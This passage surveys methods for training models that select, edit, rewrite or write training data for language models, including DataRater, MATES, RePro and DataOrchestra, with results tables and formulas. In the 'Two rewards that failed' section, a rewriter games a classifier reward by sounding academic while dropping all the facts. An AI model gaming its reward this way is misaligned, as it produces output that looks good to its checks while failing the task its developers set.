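4. The rater's parameters move in the direction that lowers the held-out loss, and the student continues with new batches.

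Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this loop with eight students of 400 million parameters each and averaged the resulting updates to the rater. They restarted the students periodically so that the rater would be trained on students at different stages of learning. Differentiating through more than two steps had little effect.

Once trained, the rater serves as a filter, and the weights are no longer needed. To discard 75% of a dataset, the developer rates four times as many texts as the student will train on and keeps the highest-rated quarter. The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the aim was to learn that dataset faster, not to do well on a particular test. Dropping text can help because the student has a limited number of training steps and learns little from a page of garbled characters.

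Calian and colleagues trained a separate rater for each of three datasets. The Pile is a large mixed collection with little filtering. C4 consists of web pages that passed strict hand-written rules, and C4/noclean is a version with much less filtering. Using the smallest students, with 50 million parameters, they tried discarding between 10% and 90% of each dataset. The best share to discard was the same for students of up to 1 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the largest students, which trained on about 25 billion tokens. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

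| Dataset | Share discarded | HellaSwag, unfiltered | HellaSwag, filtered | Held-out loss, unfiltered | Held-out loss, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 41.5% | 46.2% | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| C4 | 10% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 2.64 | 2.63 |

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across all datasets, student sizes and measures. On the two less filtered datasets, the 1-billion-parameter students also matched the unfiltered baseline with up to 46.6% less compute, counting the compute used to rate the texts but not to train the rater. Training the rater took 58.4% as much compute as training one such student, so even at the highest saving, a developer would have to train two students of this size to save compute overall.

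Although the rater learned only from students with 400 million parameters, its ratings helped students with 1 billion, which take roughly ten times as much compute to train. On C4/noclean, raters that learned from students with 150 million parameters did less well. It is unknown whether ratings from small students would still help a model a thousand times larger. Calian and colleagues computed metagradients through a 27-billion-parameter student, but only for fine-tuning with LoRA.

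In the table, the rater raised the HellaSwag score on C4/noclean by about two points, but the student trained on C4, which was filtered with hand-written rules and no rater, scored 13 points higher than the student trained with the rater. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rater's objective was to help students predict C4/noclean itself, including its clutter. But it shows how much the results depend on the objective, and that a learned filter is not automatically better than a good set of rules.

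### Predicting a document's influence

A year earlier, in *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) trained a selector without metagradients. They measured the influence of a small sample of documents directly and trained a second network to predict it for the rest. The student first trained on random text for 10,000 steps. From that checkpoint, it took a single training step on one sampled document, and the algorithm recorded how much the student's loss fell on LAMBADA, the collection of stories. Yu and colleagues repeated this for many documents, always from the same checkpoint, and fitted a small language model, BERT-base, to the results. BERT then scored the whole pool, and the student trained for the next 10,000 steps on a fifth of it, sampled to favour high scores. The cycle then repeated with new measurements.

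The selector is trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict each document's measured effect on the student, and it never receives a reward for its choices. Repeating the measurements matters because a document's value changes as the student learns. In a random sample of 80,000 documents, a Wikipedia passage about American football ranked near the very top at step 20,000 and about 23,000th at step 30,000. A selector fitted only once had a rank correlation below 0.5 with the measured influences, whereas the updated one reached about 0.7.

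Yu and colleagues pretrained students on 25 billion tokens of C4. Learned selection raised average accuracy on nine tests from 44.5% with random selection to 45.8% for a student with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4% to 47.5% for one with 1 billion. The simpler method of removing documents with similar meanings reached 45.2% and 47.1%, more than half of the improvement in each case. Still, with learned selection, the larger student matched the accuracy of random selection using 43% of the total compute, including the compute used for selection.

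MATES adds up the influence of documents as if they were independent, although the second of two near-identical pages teaches a student very little. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, found that choosing documents one by one departs from choosing the best group after only about a hundred documents, less than one training batch. Their successor, Group-MATES, measures the effect of training on pairs and predicts it as

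$$I(x_1, x_2) = I(x_1) - \alpha\left(\frac{\operatorname{sim}(x_1, x_2)}{\beta} - 1\right) I(x_2),$$

where $I(x)$ is the predicted influence of one document and $\operatorname{sim}$ is a similarity between −1 and 1. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1 and change during training. At the starting values, an exact copy adds nothing, an unrelated document adds its full influence, and a document with similarity −1 counts double.

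The test used DCLM, a dataset that had already been heavily filtered. On a combined score for 22 tasks, a student with 412 million parameters reached 0.214 with random selection, 0.223 with MATES and 0.235 with Group-MATES. With 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 0.295, 0.303 and 0.307. Group-MATES therefore scored 10% higher than random selection for the smaller student, but only 4% higher for the larger one.

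More recent selectors are designed to avoid the separate measurements. *OPUS* (2026) ranks candidates within each training step by comparing their gradients with those of a small reference set. *DAiSy* (2026), which also estimates the value of documents during training, criticizes MATES for needing extra updates to the student and for scoring the pool again after every refit. *DAiSy* leaves meta-learned selectors out of its comparisons on the grounds that they require too much compute to run on language models. Calian and colleagues compared DataRater only with unfiltered data, so these experiments don't show whether metagradients or predicted influences select better documents.

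### Mixing domains with reinforcement learning

Developers often continue pretraining a general model on a new field, such as mathematics. The model then tends to lose some of its earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Mixing in general text helps, but developers have to decide how much to add and when. *Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to decide this repeatedly during the model's training.

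Its action is a mixture, a list of shares that add up to one. A classifier sorts both the general and the mathematical text into 26 topics, which gives 52 domains. The state contains all the mixtures so far, together with the student's results after each one. The reward is the student's latest improvement, averaged over two small sets of questions, one general and one mathematical:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[S_i(\theta_t) - S_i(\theta_{t-1})\big].$$

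Here $S_i$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to the correct answers in set $i$. The agent has 2.1 million parameters, and its only inputs are shares and scores, not the documents themselves.

Testing mixtures on large students would take too much compute, so Yang and colleagues trained students of 50 million parameters on 384 randomly generated sequences of mixtures, each up to 80 decisions long, and deliberately included poor sequences. The agent first learned to imitate the sequences that best followed a few sensible rules, such as changing the mixture gradually and moving towards the new field. It then learned from all the sequences through Conservative Q-Learning, a reinforcement learning method for recorded data.

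In this method, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of choosing mixture $a$ in state $s$. With no new runs to correct it, the critic could easily overrate mixtures that do not appear in the records. A penalty therefore joins its training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{random}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{records}}[Q(s,a)]\big).$$

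Reducing the penalty lowers the predictions for random mixtures relative to those for recorded ones. The agent then shifts towards mixtures that the critic scores highly.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens of DCLM, then continued training it with a math collection of about 10 billion tokens. The agent had learned with 52 domains, but in the results below it set only the shares of general and mathematical text. RegMix, the main competing method, uses many small training runs to find one good mixture and keeps that mixture throughout training.

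| Continued pretraining | 8 general tests | 4 mathematics tests | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics only | 41.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| RegMix | 51.4 | 29.3 | 44.0 |
| Agent, imitation only | 51.9 | 31.1 | 45.0 |
| Agent, with reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 33.0 | 47.0 |

Comparing the full agent with the one trained only by imitation shows how much the reward added. The difference was 2.1 points here and ranged from 0.25 to 2.1 across three students and both ways of dividing the data, so much of the full agent's lead over RegMix sometimes came from the hand-written rules behind the imitation data. Reinforcement learning did produce a more elaborate schedule. The imitation-only agent raised the share of mathematics almost steadily, while the full agent began with mostly general text, increased the mathematics quickly, and brought back some general text at the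 end.

Yang and colleagues also used the agent, without retraining it, for a student learning to program. The student averaged 46.3 over general and coding tests, against 44.9 with a RegMix mixture fitted to coding. But its general score fell from 52.8 to 50.9, and its coding score of 28.1 was below the 32.6 from training on code alone. Reusing the agent avoids repeating the small recorded runs, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as one of the 3-billion-parameter runs. Yang and colleagues expect the agent to do worse in fields further from mathematics, such as medicine.

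### Choosing practice problems as a bandit

During reinforcement learning, a student gains nothing from problems it always or never solves, so several selectors choose problems of medium difficulty. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, the average size of its GRPO advantages is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when $p = 0.5$. But difficulty is only a proxy for how much the student will learn, since it may keep solving a problem half the time without improving.

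Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, rewarded the curator for improvement instead. Their curator is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and they call the student the actor. In each round, the curator scores 2,048 randomly drawn problems and picks 256 of them. The student writes eight solutions to each and updates its weights. The algorithm then computes how much more or less probable the updated student finds its old solutions:

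$$\hat{A}(x) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\,\big(R(y_j) - \bar{R}\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over the eight. Suppose that four solutions were correct, and that the update made each of those 20% more probable and each wrong one 20% less probable. The sum is $4 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and dividing by eight gives 0.1. This matches a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. If all eight solutions had been wrong, the reward would have been zero.

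Choosing problems this way is a bandit problem. The curator gets only partial feedback, because it learns a problem's value only if the student trains on it. A curator that always chose the problems with the best record would never learn the value of the others. A problem's value also changes as the student improves.

Gu and colleagues correct for the missing feedback by dividing each reward by the probability of choosing that problem. A problem with a 10% chance of selection has its reward multiplied by ten when it does come up, so that on average rare choices are not undervalued. In the simplest version, the curator keeps a table of probabilities $p_t(x)$ and updates it by

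$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\, e^{\eta \hat{U}_t(x)},$$

where $\hat{U}_t$ is the corrected reward and $\eta$ a learning rate. For this version they prove that the total shortfall against always choosing the best available problem, leaving aside the cost of forced exploration, grows no faster than $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$. $T$ is the number of rounds and $V$ measures how much the payoffs drift. If they drift slowly, the average shortfall per round shrinks over time. The experiments used a neural network in place of the table, and limited how far each update could move it, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

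The students were two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Gu and colleagues recorded the best accuracy in the first 100 training steps:

| Test | Qwen, random problems | Qwen, curator | Llama, random problems | Llama, curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1% | 37.6% | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| ARC-1D (finding patterns) | 26.7% | 36.4% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
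| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0% | 81.0% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The gains on ARC-1D are large for both students, and those on Countdown depend heavily on the student. AIME has only 30 questions, so the large relative improvement there reflects two more correct answers for one of the curator's students and one more for the other. On the three kinds of puzzle, Qwen reached the accuracy of random sampling in 24% to 81% fewer steps, while the curator added 9% to 19% to the running time.

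Gu and colleagues tested the reward by replacing it with the average size of the advantages, and performance fell. Curators of different sizes produced similar results, which suggests that the gain depends little on the curator's general ability. However, the reward measures improvement only on the selected problem, even though learning one problem also affects a neural network's performance on others. A problem that teaches a widely useful method may therefore receive no more reward than one whose solution the student merely memorizes.

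### The limits of the pool and the test

Selection can only change how often a student sees existing material. In the main mathematics experiment, the mixing agent's student scored 33.0 on mathematics, compared with 32.8 from training on mathematics alone. With the two other students, the scores were 32.2 against 32.5, and 30.0 against 32.1. The agent protected general skills very well, but its students learned hardly any more mathematics from the same texts. Actor-Curator has a stricter limit, because its curator gets no reward to learn from when the student can't solve any problem in the pool.

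Selection also helps more when more of the pool is poor. DataRater raised HellaSwag scores by almost five points on the Pile, but by only half a point on C4. Group-MATES produced a modest gain even on carefully filtered text. Selection also requires a lot of text. Keeping a quarter of the documents requires a pool four times as large as the training run, and MATES, which kept a fifth, needed one five times as large. Group-MATES is explicitly meant for developers who have more text than they can train on. A developer short of good text would have to repeat the selected documents or accept a shorter run.

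A selector can also discard data that doesn't help on one test but is needed for another. For example, Yu and colleagues compared Group-MATES with a fixed filter that keeps pages of high educational value. The filter raised the 1.4-billion-parameter student's world knowledge score from 0.308 to 0.336 but cut its reading comprehension score from 0.221 to 0.147. Quad, an influence-based selector, lowered reading comprehension to 0.168. Group-MATES avoided this drop, with a score of 0.225.

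Yu and colleagues saw a milder trade-off in MATES when they changed the reference test from LAMBADA to FLAN, a varied collection of instructions. Accuracy on easy science questions rose from 42.2% to 45.1%, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 59.1% to 56.2%. The overall average barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the trade-off.

A general objective does not remove the problem. On the Pile, which is more than 97% English, DataRater gave low ratings to broken encodings and scanning errors, but also to text in other languages. Those ratings make sense for predicting more of the Pile but would harm a multilingual model. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-out data underrepresents some groups of people, the rater may learn to discard text about them. Low loss can also be misleading. According to *Data Strategies for Large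 Language Models*, selecting pages for their writing style in an earlier project produced its best predictions of text but little improvement on practical tests.

One remedy is to use several objectives. *SkillRater* (2026) extends DataRater to models that handle images as well as text, and trains separate raters for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science and mathematics. *OPUS* instead builds its reference set from the 30 million tokens of pretraining text that most resemble the target benchmark. This makes the developer's preference explicit, but the selected data will cover skills missing from the benchmark only by chance. Separate raters have a similar weakness, since someone must list the skills in advance. Even with a perfect list, a selector has to accept or reject each page as a whole, so it can't keep a useful explanation without also keeping the clutter around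 it.

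## How does a model learn to edit existing text?

An editor can recover useful text from pages that a selector would reject. Some editors write a short program of edits, which ordinary software then applies to the page. Others rewrite the whole page.

Most of the editors below are small models trained to imitate a large model's edits. Two rewriters were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs and models that judged the quality of the rewritten text. None of the successful editors was rewarded for how much a student model learned from its text. Developers tested that only after they had trained the editor.

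### Edits as small programs

A model that rewrites a page has to generate about as many tokens as the page contains, but an instruction to delete lines 40 to 55 takes only a few. ProX, the method in *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), therefore edits documents through short instructions. One small model reads each document and calls either `drop_doc()` or `keep_doc()`. A second reads the remaining documents in chunks and can delete lines, replace one string with another, or leave the chunk unchanged.

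Small models can't write such programs without training. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 models decide which sample documents to keep, and write edit programs for them. They discarded programs with faulty syntax or excessive deletions, then fine-tuned models with as few as 0.3 billion parameters on the remaining programs.

In the main test, a student model with about 0.7 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens from RedPajama-V2, a large web collection. Editing the text raised the model's average score on ten benchmarks by 2.5%. Processing 60 billion tokens took about 192 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, which is very little for that much text.

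### Deriving the program from a rewrite

Llama 3 had to identify what was wrong with a page and write the repair as exact function calls. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated these tasks in *REFINEX*. They asked Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, only to write a clean version of each page. An algorithm then found the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the old version into the new one. Bi and colleagues kept only the deletions as training data, because the large model tended to introduce its own wording.

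Although its instructions allowed only deletions, it introduced 5.5 to 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, depending on the page's quality. ProX's editor introduced at most 0.3, and RefineX's can't introduce any.

Rewriting nearly 5 million pages took 12,480 GPU-hours, about seven times as much as training one 750-million-parameter student. After filtering, about 2 million examples remained for training a 0.6-billion-parameter editor. Each student then trained on 20 billion tokens. The students' average score over ten benchmarks was 41.6 with raw text, 42.4 with text from ProX's chunk editor and 42.9 with text from RefineX. When ProX's document filter first removed poor documents, the scores were 42.0, 43.5 and 44.7, so editing raised scores more on filtered text than on raw text.

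The small editor also raised the quality score of more low-quality pages (42.2%) than the large model's deletions it had learned from (38.3%). Bi and colleagues take this as a sign that the editor generalized, although removing the least reliable programs before training may also have helped.

An editor that can only delete can't put misplaced text back where it belongs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, therefore restored replacement and added insertion. Suppose that a crawler saved the page about Lake Baikal like this, and that software numbered the lines:

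```
1  Home | Photos | Book a tour
2  Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world. [Share]
3  It reaches a depth of 1,642 metres. Ice cover: January to May
4  Follow us for more travel tips!
5  © Baikal Tours. All rights reserved.
```

With UltraX's functions, an editor could write this program:

```
remove_lines(1, 1)
replace_str(2, ' [Share]', '')
replace_str(3, ' Ice cover: January to May', '')
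add_line(3, 1, 'Ice cover: January to May')
remove_lines(4, 5)
```

Running it produces:

```
Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world.
It reaches a depth of 1,642 metres.
Ice cover: January to May
```

The crawler had joined a table row to the end of a sentence. The program moves the row from line 3 to its own line, while RefineX could only have deleted it or left it there. Anyone who doubts an edit can read the program to see exactly what changed.

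To create editing programs for training, Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 clean about 2 million documents, using prompts tuned to the typical clutter of each dataset. Their algorithm matches the lines of the old and new versions by content, neighbouring lines and position. Unmatched old lines become deletions, and unmatched new lines become insertions. If two matched lines differ, the algorithm writes a replacement, including enough surrounding text that the string to be replaced occurs only once in its line. About 1.6 million examples remained after filtering, and a 0.6-billion-parameter editor learned to imitate them.

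The student models had about 1 billion parameters and trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. The table shows their average scores on ten benchmarks for five web datasets, the last two of which had already gone through a quality filter.

| Dataset | Unedited | ProX's chunk editor | UltraX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 |
| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 |
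| Ultra-FineWeb | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 |
| FineWeb-ProX-Doc | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 |

Each gain over unedited text is about one point or less. Most of the benchmark scores are based on 1,000 questions or fewer, so the consistency of the gains across datasets is better evidence than any single result.

Whether insertion helped is less clear. The editor used it on fewer than 2% of documents in every dataset. On FineWeb, the large model's prompt forbade adding words, so insertion there could do little more than rearrange text. No experiment removed insertion alone. The full set of functions scored 46.14 on FineWeb, compared with 45.35 without replacement and 44.91 without adding or deleting lines.

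Editing can also damage good pages. Zhao and colleagues tried a variant without written instructions, which tended to edit more aggressively. The student scored 45.82 when this variant edited only the lower-quality 78.5% of FineWeb, but 44.77 when it edited only the best 21.5%, which was slightly worse than with no editing.

### Rewriting pages with reinforcement learning

Some pages contain useful information that is so badly written that cutting and patching won't make it clear. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, trained models to write such pages out again. They used GRPO and started from two chat models, one with 1 billion parameters (OLMo2) and one with 4 billion (Qwen3). The training set had about 41,000 web pages. For each page $x$, the model wrote eight versions, and each version $x'$ received the reward

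$$r(x, x') = 3\,[\,q(x') - q(x)\,] + m + s + \ell.$$

Here $q$ is a quality score from 1 to 5. The other three terms reward faithfulness to the original page, and each is either 0 or 1.

| Reward | How it is computed | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, $q$ | DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rates the text on criteria such as coherence and focus | Not tested, since copying the page would earn full marks for faithfulness |
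| Meaning, $m$ | 1 if BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, is at least 0.65 | Average similarity was 0.56 instead of 0.75 |
| Structure, $s$ | 1 if a prompted model finds the same formatting, such as a list that is still a list | The rewriter put too many pages into Markdown, a simple markup format |
| Length, $\ell$ | 1 if the new version is at most 1.25 times as long as the page | The rewrites became much longer and could bring in outside information |

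GRPO compares rewrites of the same page, so training favors those that both improve quality and stay faithful to the original. If a page has a quality score of 3, a rewrite that scores 5 and passes all three faithfulness checks earns 9. A rewrite that scores 5 but fails all three earns 6, the same as one that scores 4 and passes them all. In training, the quality, meaning and structure rewards rose together while the length reward stayed high. When Yu and Xiong removed the three faithfulness rewards, quality quickly reached a high value and the other measures fell sharply.

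One example in the RePro paper is a page with five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, mixed with advertising labels and data left by the crawler. RePro dropped the clutter, kept every casualty figure and broke up the bulleted list. Although it was trained to be faithful, it also added a small claim that was not on the page, writing that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances".

The rewriter without faithfulness rewards turned the list into a four-paragraph essay on the strategy, the terrain and the commemorations. It gave 19 May 1915 as the start of the operation, although the landings began on 25 April. The essay reads well, and a judge that is given only the essay can't easily detect the wrong date. Faithfulness rewards reduce this risk, but they compare the rewrite only with its source, so a rewrite that repeats a mistake from the source can still earn the full reward.

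### Results and cost of RePro

The finished rewriters processed a pool of 72 billion tokens, or 144 billion for the largest student. A simple word-based classifier then picked equal amounts of the best original pages and the best rewrites to train the students. Comparison students trained only on the best original pages. ReWire, the main competing method, prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about each page and write an improved version. The score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect answers.

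| Student | Training tokens | Original pages | With ReWire | With RePro (1B) | With RePro (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 28.8 billion | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.363 |

Training the 1-billion-parameter RePro model and using it to rewrite 72 billion tokens took 727 hours on H100 GPUs, including 29 hours for training. ReWire took 63,360 hours for the same amount of text. The larger RePro model took 1,728 hours and did no better overall.

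Some of the gain could come from less repetition, because the students without rewrites trained on each page about four times, while those with rewrites had twice as much distinct text and trained on it about twice. But adding the next-best original pages instead of rewrites did not help the 400-million-parameter student and lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter student's score to 0.271. The rewriter supplied good text that the pool lacked. Nearly two thirds of the rewrites that passed the classifier came from pages that had originally failed it.

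Training the rewriter also clearly helped. With the 400-million-parameter student, rewrites from the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.198, and describing the rewards in its prompt raised the score only to 0.199. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.217, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the original pages. Without the faithfulness rewards, the score was 0.195, slightly worse than with the untrained model. Training the rewriter to imitate 50,000 GPT-4o rewrites gave 0.192, or 0.203 with the fuller prompt.

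The relative gain was smaller for larger students, falling from 14.5% for the smallest to 3.7% for the largest. Training the largest student for longer, on 84.7 billion tokens, raised its gain to 4.7%, so the decline may partly reflect how long each student trained. Yu and Xiong tested no student above 2.8 billion parameters.

### Two rewards that failed

Yu and Xiong also tried replacing the quality score with the word-based classifier that selects the pages. The reward soon reached its maximum, because the rewriter had learned to sound academic. Its version of the Gallipoli page describes the page instead of rewriting it, mentioning "a detailed account of the casualties" but leaving out all the numbers. The classifier works well for choosing between ordinary web pages, which weren't written to score highly on it, but it is a poor target for a model trained to raise its score.

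The other replacement was a reward for helping a student model. As in MATES, Yu and Xiong measured the influence of each rewrite on a partly trained student. Their student had 400 million parameters, and they used FLAN as the reference test. The reward stayed low throughout training and dropped to zero at the end, by which time the rewriter had stopped changing the pages.

They suspect that the signal was too fine-grained to learn from. This is plausible, since one page barely changes a student, and the effects of eight versions of the same page differ even less. GRPO would then amplify mostly random differences. Thrush and colleagues did train a writing curator with metagradients, but only for narrow goals, and it is still unknown whether their method could train an editor for general pretraining.

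### Deciding what each passage needs

RePro rewrites every page it receives, including those that were fine already. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, instead trained a model to decide how much work each passage needs. This orchestrator, with 1.7 billion parameters, reads a chunk of up to 1,024 tokens and decides whether to drop it, keep it unchanged or clean it. Cleaning can include up to three operations:

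1. A 0.6-billion-parameter model deletes lines of clutter.
2. Qwen3-4B repairs the surface of the text, such as broken tables and grammar.
3. Qwen3-4B adds explanations and background to passages rich in knowledge or reasoning.

For the second and third operations, the orchestrator also writes an instruction specific to the chunk, for example which table to fix.

The orchestrator learned by imitating plans that Huang and colleagues had already tested. A teacher model with 235 billion parameters marked worthless chunks for deletion and proposed operations for the others. The tools carried out each plan, and the teacher checked the results. It removed operations that changed almost nothing or damaged the text. If a rewrite lost information, introduced an error or left clutter, the teacher wrote a corrective instruction, and the tool tried again up to five times. The orchestrator trained on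 about 300,000 of the resulting plans.

For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues processed 40 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2. The two smaller students trained on 20 billion tokens and the largest on 30 billion. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training text | 0.5B student | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 37.6 | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| Hand-written rules | 38.8 | 40.7 | 45.4 |
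| ProX | 39.1 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| RePro, rewrites only | 37.8 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| ReWire with a 4B model, rewrites only | 38.3 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| DataOrchestra | 40.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

DataOrchestra's lead over ProX grew from 0.9 points for the smallest student to 1.9 for the largest. The RePro row is not a fair test of that method, because Yu and Xiong designed it for use alongside original pages. When Huang and colleagues mixed the best rewrites with the best original text, the smallest student did better with RePro than with ProX, but not as well as with DataOrchestra. A later section discusses how much rewritten text a student can safely be trained on.

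The improvement takes a lot of computing. Huang and colleagues measured the processing in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and trained the 0.5-billion-parameter student on text from simpler pipelines:

| Processing | Average score | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.63 | 0 |
| Drop bad chunks | 38.88 | 52 |
| Also delete lines | 39.09 | 97 |
| Also repair the surface | 38.22 | 572 |
| Also add explanations | 39.59 | 1,236 |
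| DataOrchestra | 39.99 | 782 |

Dropping chunks and deleting lines achieved about 60% of DataOrchestra's gain with an eighth of the compute. Training the smallest student took about 60 units of compute and the largest about 1,260, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Full processing is therefore hard to justify for a small model, but it adds relatively little compute if the same text is used to train a large one, or several.

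### The trade between free rewriting and faithfulness

Repairing the surface of every kept chunk made the student worse, even though the repairs were meant to preserve the content. Huang and colleagues also found that rewriting lowered some benchmark scores. With the 7-billion-parameter student, ReWire's rewrites raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, from 27.8 to 32.1, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, from 52.6 to 46.3. RePro's rewrites lowered the HellaSwag score to 47.4 and did not improve the ARC-Challenge score. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewritten text can present knowledge more plainly but loses some of the variety of human writing.

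Some of the knowledge may also come from the rewriter rather than the page. ReWire's version of the Gallipoli page adds the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, several battles and Winston Churchill's resignation. In Yu and Xiong's tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter student scored 0.312 on world knowledge with ReWire and 0.298 with RePro, which uses a smaller rewriter. They attribute the difference to facts supplied by ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model. Such additions can help a student when they are true, but the developer is then partly copying a stronger model's knowledge into the student, along with its errors, which is different from making better use of the web.

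DataOrchestra avoided the trade-off in this test by rewriting selectively. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 34.0 on ARC-Challenge and 56.0 on HellaSwag, higher on both than a student trained on unprocessed text. The orchestrator left good passages in their original words and added explanations only to chunks that seemed likely to benefit. These additions are deliberate, so its editing is not strictly faithful to the source.

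### Rewriting and judging during pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Improving Pretraining, a method from Meta that edits text during the student's own training. The method divides a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. A finished chat model can rewrite those 128 tokens while leaving the opening unchanged. If the opening is abusive, the student can then learn to continue it safely, which it could not learn from a collection without abusive text.

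A judge, also a finished chat model, compares possible continuations, which can include the original text, the rewrite and several attempts by the student. The student then trains by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the best-rated continuation more probable relative to the worst-rated one. Early in training, the judge usually rates the original or the rewrite highest. Later, it increasingly rates the student's own attempts highest.

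Tan and colleagues used a trained rewriter only for safety. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it with GRPO. For a safe passage, the reward was 1 if the rewriter copied the text exactly and 0 otherwise, which discouraged changes to harmless text. For an unsafe passage, the reward was the average of the rewrite's quality and safety scores. The safety judge was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with GRPO on passages with known labels. To judge quality and factuality, Tan and colleagues prompted GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI.

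The main experiments continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter student for 2,000 steps of 256 passages each, with a separate run for each goal. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-OSS-120B chose the student's continuation over the original model's. The other two measures are averages over five tests.

| Goal | Original model | Ordinary further pretraining | Self-Improving Pretraining |
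|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

These large gains are not evidence for rewriting, because the judge had no rewrites to choose from. In the quality and factuality runs, it chose among 16 attempts by the student, and in the safety run it chose among 16 attempts and the original text. A smaller set of experiments tested rewriting by training students from scratch for safety. Ordinary pretraining gave a safety score of 85.2, and training on the rewrites raised it to 96.7. But the win rate for quality on ordinary text hardly changed, rising from 1.3% to 1.6%. It reached 32.4% only when a judge chose between the rewrite and an attempt by the student, and the student trained on the winner.

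That judging takes a lot of compute. Comparing 16 attempts in pairs requires 120 comparisons per passage, or about 61 million over a full quality run. A model with 120 billion parameters makes every comparison, and the passages contain only about 66 million tokens of continuation. Tan and colleagues tried comparing every attempt with a single reference attempt instead, but the results got worse.

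GPT-OSS-120B also graded the final quality comparisons, using the same prompt that had produced the rewards, so some of the 86.3% may reflect its biases. On eight benchmarks with fixed answers, which are a more independent check, the average score rose from 47.6 to 50.8 in the quality run, 50.5 in the factuality run and 49.1 in the safety run. Ordinary further pretraining on the data used for the quality and factuality runs lowered the average to 46.8.

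## How does a model learn to write examples for a student to imitate?

An editor needs existing text, but fine-tuning often requires examples that are rare on the web, such as an unusual instruction with a good response or a hard problem with every step explained. A curator can write these examples itself. The student then learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning, including any mistakes they contain. A weaker student does not always learn most from a strong model's fluent text, so several groups have trained the curator on signals from the student.

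### Examples that lower the student's loss

An early version, *Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024), measured the influence of each example as MATES did, with a single training step on the student. It computed the student's loss on a reference set of GPT-4 responses. The curator was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the main student was the base version of the same model. The curator wrote four instructions from each prompt and a response to each instruction.

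Li and colleagues then formed 6,792 pairs of instructions written from the same prompt, one with positive influence ($x^+$) and one with negative influence ($x^-$). The curator trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{C_\phi(x^+ \mid p)}{C_0(x^+ \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{C_\phi(x^- \mid p)}{C_0(x^- \mid p)}\right).$$

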